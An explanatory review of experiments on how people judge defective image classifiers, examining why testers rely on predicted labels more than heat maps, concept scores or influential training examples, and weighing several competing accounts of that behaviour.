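# Why people judge a machine-learning model by its predictions rather than its explanations when looking for defects

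## How people check a model using its predictions and explanations

An image classifier is a program that has learned from labelled photographs to sort new ones into categories. Before a hospital or a company relies on one, somebody has to judge whether it is sound. That person can look at the model's predictions and, increasingly, at explanations, which are displays meant to show why it made them. Researchers have promoted explanations partly as a way to catch faulty models, but in experiments, people who were shown both judged the model mainly by its predictions. There are several accounts of why, and they differ on whether this is a mistake.

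In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked people to act as testers at a company that sells animal-recognition models. After a short guide to the ten breeds the model could name, participants saw four photographs of dogs on a screen. Each photograph came with the breed the model had predicted and a heat map in which the strongest colour marked the pixels that mattered most to that prediction. Participants had to say whether the model was ready for customers.

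The breed name is the model's prediction, its answer for one input. Researchers also call it the predicted label, or the label. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right on some set of inputs, so it depends on the inputs as well as the model. The heat map is an explanation, which is information that accompanies a prediction and is supposed to show why the model made it. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive and still not match the process that produced the answer.

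### Three kinds of explanation

Heat maps are a kind of feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its importance to the prediction. The simplest method maps the size of the gradient, |∇F(x)|, where F(x) is the model's score for "beagle" on photograph x. This shows how strongly the score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the photograph. Integrated Gradients sums gradients along a series of images from a blank picture, often all black, to the real one. The testers in the dog study saw maps from all three methods.

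Concept scores apply to a whole category rather than a single photograph. The tester picks a concept, such as floppy ears, and collects images that show it. The usual method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), fits a simple classifier to separate the model's internal activations for those images from its activations for other images. The classifier gives a direction inside the model, and the score measures how sensitive the model's output for the category is to movement in that direction. But the tester has to think of the right concept. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that if nobody tests the concept a model wrongly depends on, its scores on other concepts look much like those of a sound model.

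Influential training examples are the training photographs that most affect a given prediction. The method estimates how much the model's error on a test photograph would change if a particular training photograph were given more weight or removed, and ranks the training photographs by that estimate. This can reveal things that a heat map of the test photograph cannot. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch in the training images, and then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. The most influential training image contains the patch, which a heat map of the test image cannot highlight because the patch is not there.

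### Defects that show in the labels and defects that do not

A defect is a fault in the training data, the model's parameters or the test inputs that makes the model err or rely on the wrong things. Adebayo and colleagues sort defects by which of these three contains the fault. For the tester, it matters more whether the predictions on the screen are visibly wrong.

With three of the defects in the dog study, anyone who can recognise the breeds can tell from the predictions that something is wrong, with or without a heat map. In one, the researchers randomised the breed labels in the training data, which left the model nothing to learn. In another, they reset the weights of the network's last layer, which turns the features the network has detected into a breed. In the third, they gave a sound model images of breeds it had not been trained on, so none of its ten possible answers could be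 right.

The remaining defect was a spurious correlation, a link in the training data between the label and some irrelevant feature, which the model learns to use. The researchers put every beagle in front of a canyon, every Chihuahua in front of blue sky and every Great Pyrenees in snow. They then tested the model on photographs with the same pairings, so it could name the breed correctly from the scenery. A simpler model in the same paper shows how heavily a model can rely on the background. It learned to tell birds from dogs using pictures in which all the birds had sky behind them and all the dogs had a bamboo forest. It reached 97% accuracy both on pictures with the animals in their usual places and on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals.

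The same thing happens without any researcher arranging it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) mentions a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them and a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays. Delzer and Bender explain that ordinary testing misses such faults because developers usually draw the test data from the same source as the training data, so both contain the same correlation and accuracy stays high. Accuracy can fall sharply once the model is used where the correlation no longer holds.

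The explanation is indispensable for finding this second kind of defect. Suppose a sound model and a background-dependent model both correctly label the tester's four photographs "beagle, pug, boxer, Chihuahua". From what is on the screen, the tester can tell them apart only if the second model's heat map highlights the canyon instead of the dog. When the names are wrong, a heat map might still help an engineer find the cause, but the tester can reject the model without it. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*. They argue that explanations are useful in debugging because they expose models that are "right for the wrong reasons", while standard performance metrics are enough to detect a fault such as reset weights.

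Whether a defect shows in the labels depends on which inputs the tester sees. The background-dependent model learned to associate highways with pugs, so it might well label a beagle photographed on a highway as a pug, which would reveal the defect. A tester could therefore collect new photographs instead of reading explanations, but not if they have only the four on the screen. Other faults show in the labels some of the time. When Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels in the birds-and-dogs data, the model still scored 88% on its test set, compared with 94% for the normal model. At 88% accuracy, it would label four randomly chosen pictures all correctly about 60% of the time.

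Explanations also don't help if they accompany inputs that don't reveal the defect. Idahl and colleagues trained a model on film reviews after removing every negative sentence that contained the word "movie". On test sentences with that word, its accuracy fell to 47.5%, no better than chance. But fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contained the word, so a person who read four at random, with explanations, would have at most about a one-in-eight chance of seeing it. Participants don't face this difficulty in studies that choose inputs that always show the defect.

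### Judging a model and judging an answer

The tester is doing a model debugging task, which involves judging the model as a whole, including how it will do on photographs nobody has tried yet. Much of the research on how people use explanations instead uses the AI-assisted decision task, in which a person makes one decision at a time and may accept or reject the AI's answer. In *Show me the evidence*, for example, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people a series of factual claims, each with an AI verdict and the evidence behind it, and let them use the verdict or call for more research. The typical error in such a task is overreliance, or accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong.

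A result from one kind of task may not hold for the other, partly because the correct response can differ. When the background-dependent model answers "beagle" for a beagle in front of a canyon, a person who wants to know the breed should accept the answer, but a person deciding whether to approve the model should reject it. Judging by the label alone would lead the second person to the wrong decision.

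The dog tester can usually tell whether a label is right, but someone who wants an AI's advice often cannot. This difference in knowledge seems to affect how much attention people pay to the explanation. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that, in AI-assisted decision tasks, participants with a strong hunch that matched the AI's prediction decided quickly, sometimes without checking the explanation, while those with a weak hunch tended to study it more closely.

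The wording of the question also matters. When Warren and colleagues asked people in pilot sessions whether each claim was true or false, people often read the evidence and disregarded the AI. The researchers changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction, to turn attention back to the system. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two questions directly, using photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged their fat content. Some participants predicted what the AI would decide, and others judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help. The explanations were nearly the same in both experiments, either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. Of those predicting the AI's decision, 62% preferred the similar meals, while 63% of those making the decision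 themselves with explanations preferred the ingredient list.

Neither task involved debugging a model, so the experiment does not measure how far debugging results apply to assisted decisions, or the reverse, but it does make it unsafe to assume that they apply. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) also found that researchers had done little to establish how the simplified tasks in their studies relate to real ones.

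### Ratings, stated reasons and measured reliance

In the dog study, testers rate whether a model is ready to sell on a scale from 1 ("Definitely Not") to 5 ("Definitely"). A good tester gives a sound model a high rating and a defective one a low rating. A 3 for a defective model is also a kind of failure, because the tester has not rejected it. In the 2022 follow-up study by Adebayo and colleagues, participants used the same scale to rate whether they would recommend a model for deployment. The rating alone doesn't show the tester's reasons. A 1 for the model with the reset layer could come from the absurd breed names, an odd heat map, or both.

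Researchers can measure stated reliance by asking people what they based their judgment on. The 2020 study had testers choose a reason from four prepared answers or write their own. The prepared answers included that the heat map had, or had not, highlighted the part of the image the tester expected. A tester who weighed both the name and the map could select only one of the prepared answers. Psychologists have also found that people can give confident but false accounts of their own choices. In one well-known experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, and many participants then explained why they had preferred the face they had turned down. Researchers dispute how often people make this mistake in ordinary circumstances, so stated reasons are weak evidence but not worthless.

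The other way is to measure reliance by changing what people see and observing whether their verdicts change. The 2022 study allows this because it included a control condition with predictions but no explanations. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives an example from an AI-assisted decision task. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without written explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.20). However, explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate responses by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the interface presented the advice. Since participants were no better at catching errors, the gain must have come from following correct advice more often.

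If adding heat maps does not change people's ratings of a model, they may not have looked at the maps, or they may have studied them carefully and found nothing relevant to their judgment. Accounts of why people go by predictions disagree about which of these happens, and comparing ratings alone cannot settle it.

Studies also record trust, which readers easily confuse with reliance. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, treat trust as an attitude towards a system and reliance as a decision or action that takes its output into account. The two can differ. In the fat-content study by Buçinca and colleagues, participants said they trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients. Yet when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the ingredient lists and 63% of the time with the similar meals.

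### Four accounts

There are four competing accounts of why people rely mainly on predictions when they look for defects. The first is that a wrong prediction is better evidence of a defect than a strange heat map, so people who rely on predictions are reasoning well. The second is that reading an explanation takes effort, and people do not think the likely benefit is worth it. The third is that people anchor on whatever they learn first, typically the predictions or a stated accuracy figure, and adjust their judgment too little afterwards. The fourth is that the result comes from the design of the studies, which mostly ask a question that people can answer from the predictions alone.

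## Two experiments on how people judge defective models

The result these accounts are meant to explain comes mainly from two experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, in 2020 and 2022, in which participants did model debugging tasks. The researchers concluded from the first experiment that people rely mainly on predictions to decide whether a model is defective. That conclusion fits well with how participants treated models whose predictions were wrong. But when a defective model's predictions were right, participants mostly gave the heat map as the reason for their rating. With two of the three kinds of heat map, they rated that model lower than a sound one, though they did not firmly reject it.

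### The 2020 experiment

Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through the mailing list of a North American university. More than 80% reported some experience with machine learning, such as taking a class or training a model, and the researchers asked three questions to check people's stated expertise. The guide that testers read beforehand also explained the heat maps. Some maps marked the important pixels in white, while others used red dots for evidence for the predicted breed and blue dots for evidence of a different one.

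Testers rated five models, one sound and one with each of the four defects. The researchers chose the three kinds of heat map from methods that had done better in a test of whether randomising a model's weights changes the maps. Resetting the upper layers hardly changes the maps from some other methods, so those maps could not have helped anyone notice that defect.

Testers were told on screen to use both the output and the explanation to decide whether the model was ready to sell. The prepared reasons for a rating included two about the label, that it was wrong or correct, and the two about the heat map. Each tester answered 21 different questions, plus a repeated one to check their attention.

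The table lists the results for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, in that order. Ratings run from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most favourable.

| Model | Labels on the screen | Median ratings | Mean ratings | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Probably right | 4, 4, 3 | 3.88, 3.77, 2.81 | 30% (gradient) and 40% (SmoothGrad) said the map highlighted the expected part |
| Background-dependent | Probably right | 2, 2, 3 | 2.35, 1.98, 3.05 | Mostly that the map did not highlight the expected part |
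| Randomised labels | Mostly wrong | 1, 2, 1 | not given, 1.31, 1.94 | Overwhelmingly the wrong label |
| Reset last layer | Mostly wrong | Charted only | Not given | Wrong label, rarely the map |
| Unfamiliar breeds | All wrong | Charted only | Not given | Wrong label |

Testers rejected all three models whose labels were wrong. A model guessing among ten breeds names all four dogs on a screen correctly about once in 10,000 screens, so anyone who knew the breeds would have seen errors on almost every screen.

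One of the published figures for the random-label model must be wrong. The reported median is 2 and the mean is 1.31, but if at least half the ratings on this scale are 2 or higher, the mean is at least 1.5. The medians for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients may have been swapped, since 1 and 2 would fit the means. Either way, testers thought the model was unfit for sale.

Most of the evidence that people rely on predictions comes from these three models. Participants identified them as defective without needing the heat maps, though Adebayo and colleagues present the result as a failure because participants did not use the maps to identify defective models. When a model names the wrong breed, its map may not even look odd, because the map explains whichever breed the model named. It could highlight the whole dog even though the name is wrong.

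The stated reasons also don't establish that testers ignored the maps. As a reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper pointed out, a wrong label is more obvious than an odd explanation, so someone who noticed both and had to pick one reason would probably have chosen the label. Testers could have written that they used both, but they wrote their own answer in only 51 of 1,130 responses, and only six of those mentioned a combination. Few people may have weighed both, or few may have bothered to type an answer when a prepared one was nearly right.

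### When the labels were right

The background-dependent model is a better test of whether people use explanations, because its labels were very probably right. Adebayo and colleagues do not report its accuracy, but the test photographs kept the scenery it had learned to rely on. The testers' complaints also suggest that the labels were right. They readily complained about wrong labels when judging the other three defective models, but their main complaint about this one was its heat map.

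Adebayo and colleagues report that, with each of the three methods, a majority of testers said the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. "Majority" may mean the largest group rather than more than half, since the scale on the researchers' chart of reasons has marks only up to 40%. Still, many testers had evidently looked at the map and found something wrong with it. They had good reason to, since the researchers' measurements on the birds-and-dogs model confirmed that such maps emphasise the background.

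At least with plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps, testers also rated the background-dependent model lower than the sound model, with a median of 2 compared with 4. Adebayo and colleagues describe these testers as uncertain, because their ratings were more spread out than for the other defects and some still recommended the model. That is fair, but a median of 2 is below the middle of the scale. If the labels were right for both models, the labels cannot explain the two-point difference.

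The heat maps are the obvious explanation, but the photographs also differed. The sound model's photographs were unaltered, and some testers may have marked the background-dependent model down because its pictures looked artificial. The reasons testers gave make it unlikely that this explains the whole difference, but the experiment does not rule it out.

With Integrated Gradients, testers rated the defective, background-dependent model slightly higher than the sound one, with means of 3.05 and 2.81. The gap may be due to chance, as the researchers report no test comparing the models. Testers most often chose the same complaint about the heat map as they did with the other two methods, so finding a map odd was evidently not enough to make them rate the model below a sound one. They may have found the sound model's map odd too, which would explain why it also scored low.

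### The missing comparison

Everyone in the 2020 experiment saw a heat map with every prediction, so the experiment cannot measure how the maps affected people's ratings. If another group had judged the same models from predictions alone and given the background-dependent model a 4, that would have been strong evidence that the maps had lowered its rating, while a 2 would have meant that the maps had not affected it.

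The nearest substitute is a comparison of the three kinds of map. For the sound model, the mean rating was about one point higher with plain gradient maps than with Integrated Gradients. For the background-dependent model, it was about one point lower with SmoothGrad than with Integrated Gradients. Both differences were significant (p < 0.0001). The kind of map also made a difference of 0.6 points for the random-label model, but no significant difference for the model with the reset layer (p = 0.085) or the one facing unfamiliar breeds (p = 0.109).

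So the maps seem to have mattered most when the labels did not settle the question. The evidence is not conclusive, because even a very strange map cannot lower ratings much when they are already close to 1. The statistical tests also treat the ratings as independent, although each tester gave many.

Adebayo and colleagues also caution that testers may have relied on labels because the task was about dogs. The researchers chose breeds they knew themselves, and they leave open whether people without expertise in a field would still go by the predictions.

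### The 2022 experiment

In the second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues supplied the missing comparison by having some of their 200 participants judge models from predictions alone. Only some of the participants were practitioners, although Adebayo and colleagues describe them that way. The group consisted of 30 machine-learning researchers, 21 practitioners, 50 people with major familiarity with the field, 47 with limited familiarity and 52 with none. About half had trained a model.

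Participants again judged a model that named dog breeds, but the researchers replaced the scenic backgrounds with less natural signals: a small tag, stripes and a blur applied to the background. Each defective model had learned to associate a signal with a single breed. For example, a tag might have appeared in every training image of one breed and in none of the other nine.

To confirm that a model depended on a signal, the researchers calculated what they call a spurious score. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model did not assign to the associated breed. They then added the signal and counted how often the model changed its answer to that breed:

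score = P( f(x + signal) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

Here x is the original image, f(x) is the breed the model predicts for it, and j is the breed associated with the signal. A model counted as defective if its score was above 0.85, meaning that adding a tag would change the prediction to the associated breed more than 85% of the time. A sound model had to score below 0.1 for every signal and every breed. In the 2020 paper, the researchers reported a similar check only for the birds-and-dogs model, not for the dog-breed model that the testers judged.

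Participants saw the predictions with SmoothGrad heat maps, concept scores, influential training examples, or no explanation. The researchers also divided them at random into two groups and explicitly warned only one that the model might rely on spurious signals. The unwarned group is closer to someone who receives a finished model without knowing what might be wrong with it.

The table gives the median for every combination. An asterisk marks the results the researchers report as statistically significant. Their tests included comparisons of each explanation with the predictions-only group.

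| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, unwarned | Defective model, unwarned | Sound model, warned | Defective model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influential training examples | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |

### Unwarned participants

Without an explanation or a warning, participants gave the sound model and the defective model the same median rating of 4. They evidently saw no reason in the labels to prefer either model, so the defect probably did not show there. The researchers do not specify which photographs participants saw, but a tag on the wrong breed would usually have made the defective model give a visibly wrong answer.

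Each kind of explanation lowered the median rating of the defective model from 4 to 3. This is the clearest evidence in either experiment that people do not disregard explanations, since the group without them was otherwise in the same position. The result also suggests that the explanations were inadequate, because 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company whose testers all gave a defective model a 3 would have no clear reason to hold it back.

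A lower rating for the defective model is useful only if people still rate the sound model highly. The sound model's median rating stayed at 4 with heat maps and concept scores, but participants who saw influential training examples gave both models a 3. They had become less enthusiastic about models in general and no better at telling which one was defective.

The training examples may have helped so little because they can make a defective model look healthy. Adebayo and colleagues measured the share of the most influential training images that belonged to the same category as the test image. This share went up when a model depended on a spurious signal. Someone who does not know about the signal might see that the most influential training examples for a beagle are nearly all beagles and take this as a sign of a healthy model. The researchers warn that the measure can give false confidence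 for this reason. However, they report this result for medical images, so it may not explain what happened with the dogs.

A heat map can reveal a signal only if the photograph contains it and the map explains the category that goes with it. The person must also notice that the highlighted patch is a tag and not part of the dog. Since only one breed had the signal, maps for the other nine might not have revealed it. In the 2020 experiment, every breed had its own background, so every map for the background-dependent model could have revealed that dependence.

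This may be why SmoothGrad maps led to a median of 2 for the defective model in 2020 and only 3 in 2022. Machine-learning experience was also more common among participants in the first experiment. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

In the 2022 paper, the researchers also used computed measures to compare explanations of sound and defective models, and concluded from these comparisons that the explanations are ineffective when the signal is unknown. Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, arguing that some explanations may be effective. Their criticism concerns the computed measures and does not change the participants' ratings, which would be a problem even if the explanations contained enough information to find the defect.

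### Warned participants

Warning participants what kind of fault to look for did not change their median ratings. With SmoothGrad heat maps, the median was still 4 for the sound model and 3 for the defective one. With influential training examples, it was still 3 for both.

Only the participants who saw concept scores rejected the defective model, with a median of 2. The format may have helped, because concept scores, unlike heat maps, come with the name of the concept. If "tag" has been tested, a person who has just heard about spurious signals can check how heavily the model depends on it. Adebayo and colleagues limit the finding to visible signals, such as a tag or stripes. Their computed results suggest that concept scores do not reliably detect a background blur, even when someone tests for it.

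Part of the lower rating may have been general suspicion. Among participants who saw concept scores, the median rating for the sound model was also lower with the warning, at 3 instead of 4. Their median ratings for the two models were one point apart with or without the warning, so it seems to have made them harsher but no better at distinguishing a defective model from a sound one.

Concept scores look more useful when the comparison is with the other warned participants. Those who saw only predictions rated the sound model 3 and the defective model 4, so the warning alone did not help them find the defect. Those who also saw concept scores still rated the sound model 3 but rated the defective model 2. Neither the warning nor the concept scores alone led participants to reject the defective model, so the two seem to have worked together.

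These one-point differences deserve some caution, because there are only five possible ratings and a median can move from 3 to 4 when a few people change their minds. Warned participants without explanations had no obvious reason to prefer the defective model, so that result may well be chance. The researchers do not report the size of each group, so it is hard to judge how much the medians might vary in a repeat of the experiment.

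### What the ratings leave open about causes

The experiments show that people reject models with visibly wrong labels, and that explanations can lower their opinion of a model whose labels look right. They do not show why the second effect is so much weaker than the first.

Testers who saw wrong labels may have judged, correctly, that these were better evidence than the heat maps. Or they may have stopped looking at the first wrong breed. Either would produce the same ratings and much the same reasons. A record of how long people looked at the maps might have helped to show which happened, but the researchers report none for either experiment.

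When the labels were right, many people clearly did look at the explanations. This counts against the simplest version of the effort account, in which people skip explanations altogether. A narrower version is still possible, in which people glance at the map and notice that it is odd, but don't make the effort to work out what it implies about the model. To do that, a tester has to believe that the map reflects how the model really works, realise that the scenery predicts the breed, and foresee that the model will fail on a beagle in a park.

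Anchoring would also produce the fall from 4 to 3 among unwarned participants in 2022. People would form a good opinion of the model from its correct labels, then adjust that opinion too little when they saw the explanation. But someone who regards explanations as weak evidence, and weighs them without bias, would make the same small adjustment. To distinguish anchoring from unbiased weighing, researchers would have to vary which information people see first. The 2020 experiment showed the photographs, labels and maps together on the screen.

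The question may have kept the ratings up. Testers in 2020 had to decide whether a model was ready to sell, which is not quite the same as whether it had a defect. A person could see that the model was relying on the canyon, find that strange, and still think customers would be happy with an app that named every dog correctly. That person's rating of 3 would reflect a lenient standard for products rather than a failure to understand the heat map.

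Participants in the 2022 experiment also had to give a rationale for each rating, but Adebayo and colleagues published the ratings without the rationales. The rationales could have shown whether the people who chose 3 had noticed the signal and thought it unimportant, or had found the explanation confusing.

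## The view that wrong labels are simply better evidence

Anyone who knows dogs can see at once that "pug" is the wrong label for a beagle. Nobody can check a heat map that way, because there is no agreed right answer for what it should highlight. A good map might highlight the whole dog or only its ears, and a sound model may give some weight to the grass around it. On this view, testers who rejected a model for its wrong labels were using the better evidence.

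### Four labels against four heat maps

The likelihood ratio measures how informative an observation is. It is the number of times more probable the observation is if the model is defective than if it is sound:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if defective) / P(observation, if sound)

The tester multiplies the odds that the model is defective by the observation's likelihood ratio to get the new odds, so an observation with a ratio of 1 is useless.

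Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sound model mislabels 10% of photographs and a broken one mislabels 90%. A wrong label is then 9 times as likely if the model is broken, and four wrong labels are 9^4, or 6,561, times as likely. Suppose also that people find the heat map odd for 40% of photographs when the model is sound and 60% when it is broken. An odd map is then 1.5 times as likely if the model is broken, and four are 1.5^4, or about 5, times as likely, so even five odd maps are weaker evidence than one wrong label.

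The table shows what a tester should conclude after starting from the belief that one model in ten is broken.

| What the tester sees | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Four odd maps, no labels | 5 | 36% |
| Four wrong labels, no maps | 6,561 | 99.9% |
| Four wrong labels and four odd maps | 33,215 | 99.97% |
| Four wrong labels and four normal maps | 1,296 | 99.3% |

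A tester who has seen four wrong labels should be more than 99% sure that the model is broken, even if all four maps look normal. The maps cannot change the verdict, so the tester loses nothing by skipping them.

The example probably overstates the evidence from the maps, because it treats the four as independent. A method that draws speckled, hard-to-read maps will tend to do so for every photograph, and for sound models too. If the four maps were always all odd or all normal, four odd maps would be no more informative than one, and the ratio would be 1.5 instead of 5.

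The 60% and 40% are guesses, however. If people found 90% of a broken model's maps odd and 10% of a sound model's, a map would be just as informative as a label. The argument depends on how different broken and sound models' maps look to people.

### When the labels cannot help

Now suppose the defective model relies on the background, and the photographs on the screen have the same kind of scenery as those it was trained on. It gets 10% of them wrong, just like the sound model. Any set of labels is then equally probable from either model, so the labels have a likelihood ratio of 1. If people find the maps odd at the same rates as before, four odd maps raise the probability of a defect from 10% to 36%.

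A tester who knows nothing about the model has to consider both kinds of defect. Suppose 5% of models are broken and another 5% classify by the background. Four right labels practically rule out a broken model, so the probability of a defect falls from 10% to about 5%. It is therefore reasonable for the tester to be somewhat reassured by right labels.

If labels are better evidence, testers are justified in judging the model by its labels when they are wrong. When the labels are right, testers should look at the maps and change their minds by as much as the maps warrant. That change could be small, which would fit the middling ratings that many testers gave.

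### What the tester has to know already

There is also a theoretical argument that explanations can reveal a model's errors only to someone with relevant knowledge. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, define three functions of an input X:

- f(X) is the correct answer, such as the dog's real breed.
- g(X) is the model's answer.
- z(X) is the model's error, which is 1 if f(X) and g(X) differ and 0 if they agree.

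Once a person has seen the model's answer, an explanation derived only from the model cannot improve their judgment of z(X), which is whether the model is wrong on input X, unless they have some knowledge of the task. The proof has two cases. If the person already knows the correct answer, comparing it with the model's answer gives z(X) exactly, so the explanation adds nothing. If the person knows nothing about the task, the explanation describes the model's function g but not how g differs from the correct function f.

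Chen and colleagues illustrate the second case with an alien who understands no human language and has to judge a program that sorts texts by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the program associates this string of letters with sport, but not whether the association is correct.

Testers who know the dog breeds are in the first case, at least for the four photographs on the screen. They can see which labels are wrong, and a heat map cannot make them more certain. But the theorem concerns one input at a time, and a tester also has to predict how the model will do on other photographs. Chen and colleagues discuss debugging separately for this reason. An explanation can improve the tester's idea of what g does in general, and a tester who knows the task can then work out where g will go wrong. For example, a heat map that highlights the canyon is useful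 because the tester knows that a beagle photographed in a park is still a beagle.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which participants used a person's age and education to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. A simulated AI helped by giving an answer and highlighting one of the two facts. The main comparisons used the 70 participants who expected income to rise with both age and education and thought education mattered more. Everyone they assessed was either young with a master's degree or in their late forties with only a middle-school education.

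When the AI gave the expected answer and highlighted education, these participants agreed with it 91% of the time. When it gave the same answer but highlighted age, they agreed 84% of the time, a small but statistically significant drop (p = 0.017). When it highlighted education but gave the opposite answer, agreement fell to 22%. Changing the answer lowered agreement by 69 percentage points, compared with 7 for changing the explanation, even though participants could not look up anyone's real income.

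Another result from this experiment is less reliable. Chen and colleagues report that people agreed with the AI more often, 71% of the time against 54%, when the two facts appeared only as "feature A" and "feature B". But a table in the same paper gives agreement rates for this group that average about 45%, which would reverse the finding.

### What an explanation can add for an ideal tester

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to ask how much an explanation could improve someone's decisions. They define three quantities:

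- The theoretic value is how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with all the information about a case than with only the general odds.
- The human-complementary value is how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from that information beyond what people's unaided decisions already reveal.
- The behavioural value is how much people's decisions actually improve when they get the explanation.

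The ideal decision-maker knows how every piece of information relates to the truth and always chooses the best action. Guo and colleagues prove that this person gains nothing from an explanation after seeing the input and the prediction. If R is the best achievable average score, X the input, Ŷ the prediction and Z the explanation, then

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

If an explanation is defined as something calculated from the input and the prediction, it cannot contain any information that those two lack. It can still help people, who may not extract everything from the input on their own.

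This result does not support ignoring heat maps when a tester is trying to find out which kind of model is on the screen. The map depends on the model's internal workings as well as on the photograph and the label, so even an ideal tester could learn from it.

An explanation can contain much more information than its reader uses, as Guo and colleagues' example of a model audit shows. They trained two language models, one on toxic comments and one on other comments, and the task was to tell which model had continued a piece of text. The explanations described features that were active inside the model. The three most important features provided nearly all the useful information, leaving a gap of about 4% of the theoretic value. But another language model, standing in for the human judge, improved its accuracy by only 2 percentage points with three features and 4 with five. Because the judge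 was a language model, the result is not direct evidence about people.

### Explanations that persuade

If explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong answers, finding one convincing is not evidence that its answer is right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high-school graduates and gave each of them eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an AI answer, which was wrong half the time. The participants judged whether the answers were right and earned a bonus for judging correctly.

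Each group had 25 people. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw an argument for it, arguments for and against it, the AI's written reasoning, or a summary of that reasoning.

| Shown with the problem | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |
| Written reasoning | 75% | 54% |
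| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |

The argument for the answer made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. The increase for wrong answers was small, at four points, and could easily be chance because each group judged only about 100 of them.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In their data, the rate was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw only the answer, and was 43.9% among those who also saw an argument for it. This contradicts their conclusion that one-sided explanations increase false trust. The explanations seem to have helped people a little, mainly by leading them to accept more right answers.

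Participants' ratings of the written reasoning are better evidence of persuasion. When they found the reasoning helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time but judged correctly only 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged correctly 67% of the time. Their sense of understanding the explanation was therefore a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

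Explanations did little to help people who could check the answer themselves. On problems where participants said they knew the answer immediately, they judged the AI correctly 80% of the time with no explanation and between 62% and 79% of the time with one. On problems they said they could not solve, they judged it correctly 47% of the time without an explanation and 51% to 59% with one. These subgroups are small, but the pattern fits what Chen and colleagues' theory would predict for people who already know the right answer. A tester who knows the breeds is in a similar position.

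Heat maps can also affect people for reasons unrelated to their content, even though they contain no argument for an answer, unlike written explanations. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an earlier AI-assisted decision study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Heat maps of the important words improved accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and maps that highlighted words at random improved it by 7 points (3 to 10). Most of the benefit evidently did not depend on which words the maps highlighted.

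### Looking at more outputs instead

A larger and better-chosen set of outputs can sometimes reveal a defect that four labels do not. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) mention Twitter's image-cropping program, whose users discovered from the crops alone that it favoured white people over people of colour.

Sixt and colleagues tested whether explanations do better than a simple display of a model's outputs. Their model distinguished two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, by the position of their legs, but it had also learned to use the animals' colour and the shape of the blocks that formed their bodies. Participants had to say whether each of five attributes, including these three, was relevant to the model. The task resembled model debugging because it concerned what the whole model relied on, although participants did not have to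 say whether the model was sound.

The researchers chose this question partly because, in their pilot studies, people called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. They recruited 240 people for the main study and analysed the answers of 192. Each participant saw one of three displays:

- A grid of 50 images, sorted into five columns from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy" according to the model's output.
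- Counterfactuals, which are altered versions of an image that show what would make the model more inclined to one answer or the other.
- Concepts that a program had found inside the model, with example images and highlighted regions.

People who saw the plain grid were right 80.8% of the time and those who saw counterfactuals 84.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). Those who saw concepts were right only about 32% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, and were confused when the highlighted region covered the whole animal.

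The averages were similar, but the results differed between attributes. Counterfactuals were better than the grid for discovering that the model used colour, with 82% correct against 59%. They were worse for discovering that the model did not systematically use the background, with 79% correct against 96%. The background also changed slightly in the altered images, and some participants took this as a sign that it mattered.

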